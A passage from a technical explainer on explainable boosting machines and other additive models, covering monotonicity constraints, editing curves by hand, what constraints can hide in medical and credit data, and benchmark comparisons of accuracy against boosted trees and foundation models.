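The rule is also stricter than it has to be, since $x_3 + x_4 + x_3x_4$ is monotone and contains an interaction. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, looked for a way to keep such interactions. They considered it very hard to add constraints to the EBM algorithm itself, because it fits main effects and pairs in separate stages. Their alternative, monotone GAMI-Tree, has four steps:

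1. Filter the pairs. Fit a GAM and use its residuals to select the strongest pairs, for example with FAST.
2. Fit XGBoost with monotonicity constraints, allowing only the selected pairs to interact.
3. Parse the trees. A leaf that depends on one feature adds its value to that feature's curve, and a leaf that depends on two adds its value to their heatmap.
4. Purify the heatmaps by moving single-feature effects into the curves.

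The second step makes the model monotone, because XGBoost's constraints apply to the whole tree, whether it uses one feature or two. The last two steps keep it monotone because they rewrite the model without changing its predictions. XGBoost also fits main effects and pairwise interactions together, which avoids the errors of two-stage fitting.

The method works only if no branch of a tree combines three features, since a heatmap couldn't show their joint effect. XGBoost's documentation suggests that a branch could combine three features when two selected pairs share one. Hu and colleagues read the source code, ran experiments and concluded that the documentation is wrong and that XGBoost requires all the features in a branch to belong to the same selected pair.

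The comparison between the method and an EBM used two simulated outcomes. The first was a sum of four rising curves, and the second was $\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3 + x_4 + x_3x_4$. Each simulation had 15,000 rows, half for training and a quarter each for validation and testing.

| Outcome | Measure on test data | Monotone GAMI-Tree | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four curves, numerical | RMSE | 1.984 | 1.985 |
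| Four curves, yes-or-no | AUC | 0.670 | 0.668 |
| Two pairs, numerical | RMSE | 2.013 | 2.015 |
| Two pairs, yes-or-no | AUC | 0.725 | 0.725 |

The two methods perform almost equally well. The noise in the numerical outcomes has a standard deviation of 2, so both models are close to the lowest possible error, and with 3,750 test cases, chance alone would move an RMSE by about 0.02. Hu and colleagues ran each simulation only once, so differences in the third decimal place are not meaningful. The evidence that the constraint reduces overfitting is slightly better. On the second outcome, the EBM fitted the training data more closely (RMSE 1.973, against 1.987) but did no better on the test data.

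The models' plots differed more than their errors. The EBM's fitted surfaces had wiggles and reversals that the true functions do not have. Monotone GAMI-Tree's surfaces had neither, but its surface for $x_3$ and $x_4$ had jumps in the middle and varied along an edge where the true function is constant.

These simulations were also favourable to constraints, because the true functions rose in every feature, the features were independent, and both algorithms received the correct number of pairs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint can reduce accuracy when the true function is not monotone. The simulations don't show how the method performs with correlated features, which cause most of the difficulties with constraints.

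### A monotone model with a falling curve

Even in these simulations, some of monotone GAMI-Tree's main-effect curves dipped slightly. With independent features, a purified curve is the average of the model's predictions over all the other features, and an average of rising functions also rises. Hu and colleagues attribute the dips to numerical approximation. They add that with dependent features, the curves are not guaranteed to rise even in theory.

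For example, let $x_1$ have three equally common levels and $x_2$ be 0 or 1. The model predicts 0 whenever $x_2$ is 0. When $x_2$ is 1, it predicts 0, 1 and 1 for the three levels of $x_1$. The prediction never falls as either feature rises.

| $x_1$ | Cases with $x_2 = 1$ | Prediction if $x_2 = 0$ | Prediction if $x_2 = 1$ | Average prediction | Purified main effect of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
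| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.11 |

The purified curve for $x_1$ falls by 0.17 from level 1 to level 2, although the model treats these two levels identically. The average prediction falls by 0.4 between them, only because fewer cases at level 2 have $x_2 = 1$. Raising $x_2$ adds 0 to the prediction at level 0 of $x_1$ and adds 1 at the other levels. Purification sets the main effect of $x_2$ between these values, at 0.58. This main effect accounts for 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.23 of the fall, and the remaining 0.17 goes into the curve for $x_1$.

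The model is monotone, but a reader who saw only this curve would conclude that the constraint had failed. Correcting the curve with isotonic regression would make the model non-monotone. The correction would set the curve to 0.19 at both levels 1 and 2, lowering every prediction at level 1 by 0.08 and raising every prediction at level 2 by the same amount. For cases with $x_2 = 0$, the prediction would then fall from 0 to −0.08 as $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1.

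An analyst should therefore test monotonicity on the predictions, or on the curve and heatmaps together, before correcting the curve of any feature that also appears in a pair term. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the main effect of a monotone feature should be monotone, and how purification could enforce this.

### When rising curves are not enough

Some requirements compare two features. For example, a payment 60 to 89 days late should count for more than one 30 to 59 days late. Chen and Ye distinguish a weak and a strong version of this requirement. In the weak version, an increase in the more serious feature must add at least as much risk as the same increase in the other, but only when the two start from equal values. The strong version requires this whatever the starting values.

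A model made only of curves often can't satisfy the strong version. Every step in the more serious feature's curve would have to be at least as large as the largest step in the other curve. If the more serious feature's curve flattens out anywhere, the other curve has to be flat everywhere. Curves for late payments usually flatten out, because the fifth late payment adds less information about a borrower than the first.

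Chen and Ye show the consequence with a neural additive model of credit data. It satisfied individual monotonicity and the weak version, and gave these scores:

| Number of late payments | 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

An applicant with one late payment of each kind gets a risk score of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If the applicant leaves the most recent debt unpaid for another month, it moves into the 60–89 day column, which then holds two late payments, and the score falls to 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4. Paying later lowers the predicted risk even though all three curves rise.

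Putting the three features into a single joint function solved this. The first applicant now gets 3.1 and the second 3.2, and AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.800 before. The joint function is harder to read, because a function of three features can't be shown in a single plot. Chen and Ye print it as a set of tables, which is practical only because the counts are small. They also found the original problem in the COMPAS data, where the additive model predicted a higher risk of reoffending for someone with one felony and one misdemeanour than for someone with two felonies.

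The method enforces monotonicity by penalizing violations and increasing the penalty until the measured violations disappear. It checks a grid of points, so it doesn't guarantee monotonicity between them.

### Editing curves by hand

A monotonicity constraint applies to the whole range of a feature, even if only a small part of the curve is implausible. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a tool that lets users select and edit part of an EBM's curve on screen. They can drag the selected part up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it to match a neighbouring bin, delete its effect or make it monotone. The monotone option runs isotonic regression on the selected bins, weighted by their counts. The tool recalculates accuracy after each edit, shows which groups of people the edit affects, and keeps a history in which users can explain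 and undo changes.

A physician on the team used it to edit a model that predicted which of 26,564 children in a hospital needed treatment for sepsis. The physician made the temperature curve rise between 104 and 105.5°F, where it had several small dips, so that a feverish child would not miss treatment because of a dip. Constraining the whole curve would have been wrong because both low and high temperatures raise the risk.

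The physician wanted the risk to keep rising for breathing rates above normal. A straight line would have achieved this, but it would have removed a plateau at rates common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who usually don't have sepsis. Isotonic regression removed the dips and kept the plateau.

Other edits reflected a preference about which errors to avoid more than a medical fact. The model gave a lower risk to children with extremely low blood pressure, though those readings were probably measurement errors. The physician raised their risk anyway, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that this preference would differ in prostate cancer screening, where false alarms do more harm.

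They also edited the pneumonia model, in which the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. Flattening the curve there affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool, turned two correct predictions into false alarms and lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, since women live longer. For asthma, the team deleted the term instead of reversing it, and called this a step in the right direction that might need further adjustment.

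The accuracy display is of limited use for judging such edits, because the validation patients received the same kind of care as the training patients. An edit that removes a treatment effect should therefore make predictions slightly worse on those data even if the edit is right. A small loss shows only that the edit affects few predictions, so it is not evidence that the edit is justified.

Experts don't always agree on what to edit. In a study with seven data scientists, one task concerned a model of loan repayment. The model gave applicants with a debt-to-income ratio near zero lower repayment scores than those with a ratio of 3%. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with hardly any debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to make the relationship monotone and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt.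 Another wanted to ask finance experts first, and another left the pattern alone. One of the two who raised the scores also worried that the tool would let people "just add whatever relationship they want".

Researchers can also edit heatmaps by hand. After finding the implausible dip for shallow groundwater, Hsiao and colleagues fitted monotone curves to the plausible parts of the EBM's curves and replaced the rest with these fits. They then replaced heatmap values that contradicted physics with values built from the corrected curves. In one such region, with strong shaking and groundwater less than 1.2 metres deep, the original heatmap lowered the predicted risk by 0.7, based on 35 sites of which only two had slid. The edits lowered accuracy by 4–5%. If an unmeasured soil type protected those sites, as the researchers suspect, the edited model is wrong about them but may be safer for shallow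 groundwater elsewhere.

### What a constraint can hide

Monotonicity constraints can be useful when several models predict equally well, because the data alone can't show which one is right. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. A neural network and an XGBoost model trained on the same records learned very different relationships between cancer stage and survival, and both sometimes predicted better survival for a worse stage. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which features should have a consistent direction and added their answers to XGBoost as constraints, which did not reduce its performance. Medical knowledge is a reasonable way to choose between models in such cases.

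In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used XGBoost to predict the return of bladder cancer in 435 patients from a British trial, with and without monotonicity constraints on seven features. They then made one feature worse for each patient, held the others fixed and checked whether the predicted risk fell. In the unconstrained model, a worse tumour stage lowered the predicted risk for 74% of patients. The constraints reduced this to zero by construction. AUC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference well within chance.

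The unconstrained model had followed the data. Cancer returned in 45% of patients at the lowest stage (Ta), 28% at the next (T1) and 19% with the flat, aggressive form called Tis. When the rates fall but the constraint forbids a decrease, the closest permitted curve is flat. Isotonic regression on these three rates, weighted by the number of patients, gives the overall rate of 35.2% for every stage. The constrained XGBoost model behaved similarly. Stage dropped to 17th of 18 features in importance, and Abbas and colleagues say that the constraint "silences" it. Such a model has not learned that a worse stage means a higher risk. In an EBM, the stage curve would be a flat line, which a reader could mistake for evidence that stage doesn't matter.

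Abbas and colleagues think that patients with advanced tumours probably got more aggressive treatment, as in the pneumonia data. They argue that a model with no stage effect is safer than one with a reversed effect, because treatment may differ elsewhere. They can't fully separate treatment from severity in these data, but they cite earlier evidence that fits their explanation. In patients on maintenance treatment with BCG, an immunotherapy, stage predicts progression and death, while the number of tumours and earlier recurrences predict whether the cancer returns. The same evidence could also mean that the expected direction is out of date for this outcome, because the risk tables behind the constraints date from before this treatment became common. If so, the constraint would suppress a real pattern.

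The constrained model also used the 11 unconstrained features to make up for the lost ones. Abbas and colleagues had removed composite features that encode stage so that the model couldn't use them to bypass the constraint. Any remaining feature related to stage or treatment could still carry part of the reversed pattern, and a test that changes one feature at a time would not detect it.

In the same study, patients with more tumours had more recurrences, as expected, but the unconstrained model lowered the predicted risk for 20% of patients when their number of tumours increased. With so few patients, these reversals are probably noise, and the constraint removed them without contradicting the overall pattern.

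An analyst can first fit the model without constraints and look at the curves to see which kind of reversal a constraint would remove. A few small dips in an otherwise rising curve are probably noise. A long fall based on many cases needs an explanation from the people who collected the data or treated the patients. If the cause is a fault in the data, such as missing values replaced with an average, the analyst should repair the data, because a monotone curve would hide the fault and leave the predictions wrong.

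Another check is to reverse the constraints. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) did this with XGBoost models of credit risk. On a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, constraints in the expected directions lowered AUC by 0.2% and the opposite ones by 21%, so the data strongly support the expected directions. On a dataset of Polish companies, the reversed constraints lowered AUC by only 1.6 times as much as the expected ones. Such a small difference is a reason to re-examine the directions one feature at a time. Koklev also recommends leaving features such as age unconstrained unless the data support a single direction, because their effects are often U-shaped.

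Another advantage of correcting the curve after fitting is that the original curve still exists. An analyst can publish both curves side by side, with the number of cases in each bin, so that readers can judge whether the correction removed noise or a real pattern.

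## What these choices cost in accuracy

Adding heatmaps, changing the bins and forcing curves to rise all affect a model's accuracy as well as how its plots look. Comparing EBMs with models that have no readable plots gives a baseline for judging any loss of accuracy.

### EBMs on current benchmarks

The most careful comparison is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which tested 16 kinds of model on 51 real datasets with between 748 and 150,000 cases, after rejecting about 1,000 others as duplicates, artificial or otherwise unsuitable. It tested most models in three versions: one with default settings, one with the best of 200 random combinations of settings, as chosen by cross-validation, and an ensemble that combined the predictions of several tuned models of the same kind.

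The ratings use the Elo system from chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and a model rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of doing better on a dataset. CatBoost and LightGBM, like XGBoost, are programs for ordinary boosted trees. The last column shows how far, on average, the lowest error on a dataset was below the tuned model's error.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned ensemble | Shortfall when tuned |
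|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1432 | 1475 | 1489 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 | 9.0% |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 | 9.4% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1236 | 1292 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1150 | 1201 | 15.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 | 31.4% |

According to these ratings, a tuned LightGBM model should beat a tuned EBM on about 77% of datasets, but usually not by much. If the best model on a dataset had an AUC of 0.900, average shortfalls would put LightGBM at 0.890 and the EBM at 0.882. On two of the 51 datasets, an EBM had the lowest error of any model.

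With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM score almost the same. Tuning raises LightGBM's score by 244 points but the EBM's by only 34. One likely reason is that tuning could change how many features a LightGBM tree combines, but could hardly change the EBM's number of pair terms. The search varied the setting for pair terms only between 0.95 and 0.999. If this setting is a multiple of the number of features, like InterpretML's older default of 0.9, every tuned EBM had about one pair term per feature. The current defaults of three and five per feature might do better, especially on regression.

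Even the default EBM in this benchmark is an average of eight EBMs, each trained on a different part of the data. For a numerical outcome, an analyst can average their tables into a single set of curves and heatmaps that gives the same predictions. For a yes-or-no outcome, averaging the models' probabilities gives predictions that no single set of tables reproduces exactly. The EBM with the highest rating therefore can't always be plotted as one set of curves and heatmaps.

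The benchmark also includes tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on a huge number of datasets. They take a new dataset's training cases as input and predict without further fitting. By 10 June 2026, according to a copy of the leaderboard in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the foundation model TabPFN-3 had 1,673 points with default settings, compared with 1,433 for the best LightGBM entry and 1,272 for the best EBM entry. These scores imply odds of about 10 to 1 that TabPFN-3 would beat the EBM on a dataset.

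The gap between the LightGBM and EBM ensembles had shrunk from 240 Elo points to 161 since 2025. The EBM's training time had more than doubled while LightGBM's had stayed the same, so someone had probably rerun the EBM with a newer release or different settings. But Elo ratings also shift when new models enter the comparison, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that EBMs have improved.

All these results come from random splits, where the test cases resemble the training cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models, none of them an EBM, on 142 datasets, including some where the task is to predict for a later period or for new groups, such as a hospital that was not in the training data. Foundation models did well on datasets of up to 100,000 rows, while boosted trees and conventional neural networks were still ahead on larger datasets and new groups.

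A related model gives some evidence about accuracy on unfamiliar cases. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built a GA2M from splines, with a term for every pair of features. For each of 40 regression datasets, they used an algorithm to search for a connected region that was hard to predict, then trained on the rest of the data and tested on that region. The spline model's accuracy fell less than LightGBM's between familiar cases and the held-out region (p = 0.006).

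Additivity may have helped. If the training data contain no 65-year-olds with high blood pressure, an additive model can still estimate the effect of being 65 from 65-year-olds with normal blood pressure. But the splines are also smooth, while an EBM's curves have steps like LightGBM's trees, so an EBM might not have the same advantage.

The same spline model ranked in the top third of about 30 models on a collection of 300 datasets. The two benchmarks are hard to compare because only 39 of the 300 datasets would meet the selection criteria of Erickson and colleagues, so this result doesn't show that the spline model is more accurate than the EBM.

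Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from 68,500 model runs. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other models, including XGBoost and CatBoost, on ten classification and ten regression datasets, and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means that an additive model can sometimes match the accuracy of a less readable one, as the larger benchmark also shows, but an analyst can't count on it for a new dataset.

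### Random forests as the yardstick in 2012 and 2013

The claim that additive models are nearly as accurate as full-complexity models is more than ten years old and was originally based on comparisons with random forests. In the 2012 study by Lou and colleagues, a random forest averaged 0.84 on a scale where lower is better and a spline GAM scores 1.00. The best tree-based GAM scored 0.95, so using trees instead of splines for the curves closed about a third of the gap.

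The accuracy gap between the two methods varies widely across datasets, which the averages don't show. On the concrete data, the tree-based GAM had a slightly lower RMSE than the forest (4.89 against 4.98). In telling the letters A–M from N–Z, the GAM misclassified 17.2% of cases and the forest 6.2%. The insurance data are of little use for judging either method, because only 5.97% of those customers were positive cases. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would have had an error rate of 5.97%, the same as the forest's.

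In 2013, Lou and colleagues added pair terms and tested the resulting GA2Ms on ten datasets. The first five rows show error rates and the next five show RMSE. The number of pairs for each of the smaller datasets follows from its number of features.

| Dataset | Pair terms | GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 120 | 17.84% | 8.62% | 6.16% |
| Gisette | 1,000 | 3.95% | 2.91% | 3.25% |
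| Magic | 45 | 14.85% | 13.88% | 12.45% |
| Spambase | 1,000 | 5.09% | 4.78% | 4.76% |
| Physics | 1,000 | 28.83% | 28.20% | 28.48% |
| Pole | 1,000 | 21.62 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| California housing | 28 | 5.76 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| CompAct | 210 | 2.74 | 2.53 | 2.45 |
| Delta | 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| MSLR10k | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Average relative to GAM, classification | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
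| Average relative to GAM, regression | | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Much of the average improvement comes from two datasets, Letter and Pole (a telecommunications problem), where pair terms halved the error. On the other eight datasets, the average relative error was 0.91 for the GA2M and 0.90 for the forest. Pair terms could reduce the error only a little on most of these eight, because the forest was not much better than the plain GAM either.

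The Letter dataset describes each image of a letter with 16 measurements, which individually reveal little about its shape. Adding pair terms closed 79% of the gap between the GAM and the forest, but the forest still made over a quarter fewer errors than the GA2M. The GA2M already contained every possible pair, so the remaining difference probably comes from interactions among three or more features.

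The 2013 result still holds, because EBMs do slightly better than random forests on the newer benchmark. But random forests are no longer close to the best available accuracy. CatBoost with default settings has a rating 282 points above a tuned random forest, so it should beat the forest on about 84% of datasets.

### Accurate models with a thousand heatmaps

Lou and colleagues concluded that GA2Ms can be both intelligible and accurate. However, the models in their accuracy tables contained every pair of features on the smaller datasets and 1,000 pairs on the larger ones. In their case study of MSLR10k, a dataset about ranking search results, they plotted the ten most important curves and the ten most important heatmaps. The full model had 136 curves and 1,000 heatmaps, so readers saw less than 2% of the terms that produced the reported accuracy.

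Each of the 1,000 heatmaps is readable individually, and the model's sum is still exact. An engineer who wants to know which features matter most may need only the top twenty plots, but an auditor who has to rule out an unacceptable effect would need to check every plot. The study therefore shows that an accurate model can consist of readable parts, but not that a person could read the whole model.

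The choice of pairs mattered as well as their number. As a comparison, Lou and colleagues added 1,000 random pairs instead of the 1,000 that FAST ranked highest:

| Dataset | Possible pairs | No pairs | Random pairs | FAST's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 1,128 | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.59 |
| Physics | 3,003 | 28.83% | 28.82% | 28.20% |
| Gisette | 12.5 million | 3.95% | 3.53% | 2.91% |

On Pole, 1,000 random pairs include 89% of all possible pairs, so they were bound to do nearly as well. On Physics, random pairs gave no improvement. On Gisette, they gave 40% of the improvement, although they covered fewer than one in 10,000 possible pairs. One explanation is that many of Gisette's 5,000 features carry similar information, so a random pair can often stand in for a useful one. If so, a heatmap can improve the predictions without identifying the features that really interact.

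### How many pairs are worth adding

Plotting accuracy against the number of pairs would show when extra heatmaps no longer improve accuracy enough to justify including them. Lou and colleagues did not do this because searching for the best number took a lot of computation and surplus pairs did little harm. The available comparisons test only a few different numbers of pairs, and they suggest that classification often needs few. In the earlier examples with intensive-care records, incomes and loans, the extra pairs improved the accuracy measures by at most 0.4%.

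Regression seems to need more pairs, since InterpretML's developers suggest 25 to 50 per feature when only accuracy matters. A dataset with 20 features has only 9.5 pairs per feature, and a dataset needs at least 51 features to have 25. For most datasets, following this advice therefore means including every pair. The developers don't report how much accuracy an analyst loses by stopping at five pairs per feature.

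The spline model of Dimitriadis and colleagues also included every pair of features. A version without pairs did worse on all the datasets they tried, but early tests of three-feature terms showed no significant improvement. That lack of improvement is consistent with the MJBoost models, most of which had little variance from higher-order terms, except on the video game data.

An analyst can draw the missing curve for their own data:

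1. Fit EBMs with 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 pairs per feature to the same training cases.
2. Measure every model's error on the same held-out cases, and repeat with other splits to see how much the errors vary.
3. Do the same with a tuned boosted-tree model, as a reference.
4. Choose the smallest EBM whose error is within the normal variation of the best EBM's error.
5. Measure the chosen model's error on a third set of cases, because the held-out cases have already influenced the choice.

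If the boosted trees do clearly better than an EBM with every pair, the data may contain interactions among three or more features. More heatmaps can't capture these, so the analyst may need to create a new feature that does. If the trees are no better than a model without pairs, there is little reason to include heatmaps.

### What coarser bins lose

The number of bins has a much smaller effect on accuracy. The 2013 models used 256 bins per feature, and Lou and colleagues reported that this binning rarely hurt performance. The tuning options that InterpretML's developers supplied for the 2025 benchmark don't include the number of bins, which fits their advice that going above 1,024 changes little.

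Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly over its range, and the model gives each of k equal bins the correct average. Binning then loses 1/k² of the effect's variance if the true effect is a straight line, and about 1/k if it is a single jump near the middle of the data, halfway between two cuts.

| Bins | Loss for a straight line | Loss for a badly placed jump |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
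| 16 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 0.002% | 0.4% |
| 1,024 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Even 16 bins capture almost all of a gradual effect, so an analyst who wants a simpler plot loses very little accuracy. An abrupt effect needs more bins or a cut at the threshold. If the analyst knows the threshold, two bins are enough to represent the jump exactly.

Smoothing can improve accuracy as well as readability. According to InterpretML, more smoothing rounds seem to give better regression models, but it keeps the default at 500 to limit fitting time.

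### What constraints lose

A monotonicity constraint causes little loss of accuracy if the true relationship is monotone, because it mainly removes noise. The simulations with monotone GAMI-Tree and the data on 150,000 borrowers are both consistent with this.

A monotonicity constraint can greatly reduce accuracy when the true relationship changes direction. In the earlier example of a U-shaped curve over five bins, the closest rising curve misses 66% of the variance of the feature's effect. If the feature accounts for a tenth of the variance of the model's predictions, the constraint removes 6.6% of the predictions' variance, unless correlated features compensate.

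As with edits made by hand, a loss of accuracy on data from the same source doesn't prove that a constraint is wrong.

### EBM, GAMI-Net and GAMI-Tree

An analyst can also keep the model's form but fit it differently. *GAMI-Net* (2020) presents a GA2M that uses neural networks for its curves and pair terms, and compares it with an EBM on 20 regression datasets of 500 to 20,640 cases each. Neither model was consistently better. The paper suggests that GAMI-Net is likely to do better when the true curves are smooth, and the EBM when they consist of flat steps.

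The tree-based alternatives from Hu and colleagues, GAMI-Tree and GAMI-Lin-T, were only slightly more accurate than an EBM on the bicycle-rental and home-loan data. In all these comparisons, the researchers were testing an algorithm they had developed.

GAMI-Tree was clearly ahead only in the simulations with correlated features, where the EBM usually had few pair terms. Analysts therefore have more reason to try several algorithms when their features are strongly correlated than when the features are nearly independent.

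### Why a restricted model can keep up

A full-complexity model can represent everything that a GAM can, so it may seem that it should always predict at least as well. It doesn't, because it has to learn from a limited sample. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of models trained on many different samples. Variance measures how much those models' predictions differ from one another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. An additive model has high bias if the data contain interactions, but it usually has lower variance because it is less able to fit random patterns in one sample.

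Suppose a heatmap has 8 bins per feature and the noise has a variance of 1. Of its 64 cells, 49 values are left to estimate once the main effects are fixed. If the program estimated them freely from n cases, they would add about 49/n to the expected squared error. Twenty features have 190 pairs, with 9,310 such values in total:

| Cases | Added error from 10 heatmaps | Added error from all 190 |
|---|---|---|
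| 10,000 | 0.049 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.093 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.009 |

If leaving out all the interactions raises the error by 0.05, adding every pair makes the predictions worse with 100,000 cases and better with a million. If the ten pairs that really interact are known, adding only those improves the predictions with 100,000 cases and makes little net difference with 10,000. A real EBM needs less data than this because it doesn't estimate each cell separately, which also helps explain why surplus pairs did little harm in 2013.

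Lou and colleagues (2012) measured the trade-off between bias and variance in GAMs. They set aside 20% of each regression dataset for testing and trained ten models on different random samples of the rest. Spline GAMs had very low variance but sometimes higher bias. The best tree-based GAMs had lower bias and only slightly more variance. When the trees were too large, the increase in variance outweighed the reduction in bias.

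The effect of tree size is clear in their accuracy results for regression, where a spline GAM again scores 1.00:

| Leaves per tree | Single trees | Average of 100 trees at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 1.09 |

All these models are additive, so the larger trees did not let them represent interactions. The larger trees only made it easier to fit noise in the individual curves. Averaging reduced this overfitting but did not eliminate it.

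In the same study's artificial data, by contrast, the restriction was exactly right, because the outcome was a sum of six curves plus noise. The random forest's reported error was about 18 times that of the best tree-based GAM. The forest could have represented the same function, but it had to learn from the data that the features don't interact.

More data reduces variance but not the bias from missing interactions, so the advantage of a restricted model should shrink as datasets grow. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviews 143 papers covering 430 datasets. Neither kind of model was consistently better, but, as expected, neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets. They also tended to do better on datasets with more features. The neural networks' advantage narrowed over time. The review combines published comparisons in which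 researchers may have tuned one model more carefully than the other, so it is better evidence for the general pattern than for the size of the difference.

However, an EBM won't necessarily match the best models on a small dataset. Foundation models have learned from other datasets which patterns are common, so they can have low variance without being additive. In the 2025 benchmark, they were strongest on small datasets, where an additive model might otherwise have had the greatest advantage.
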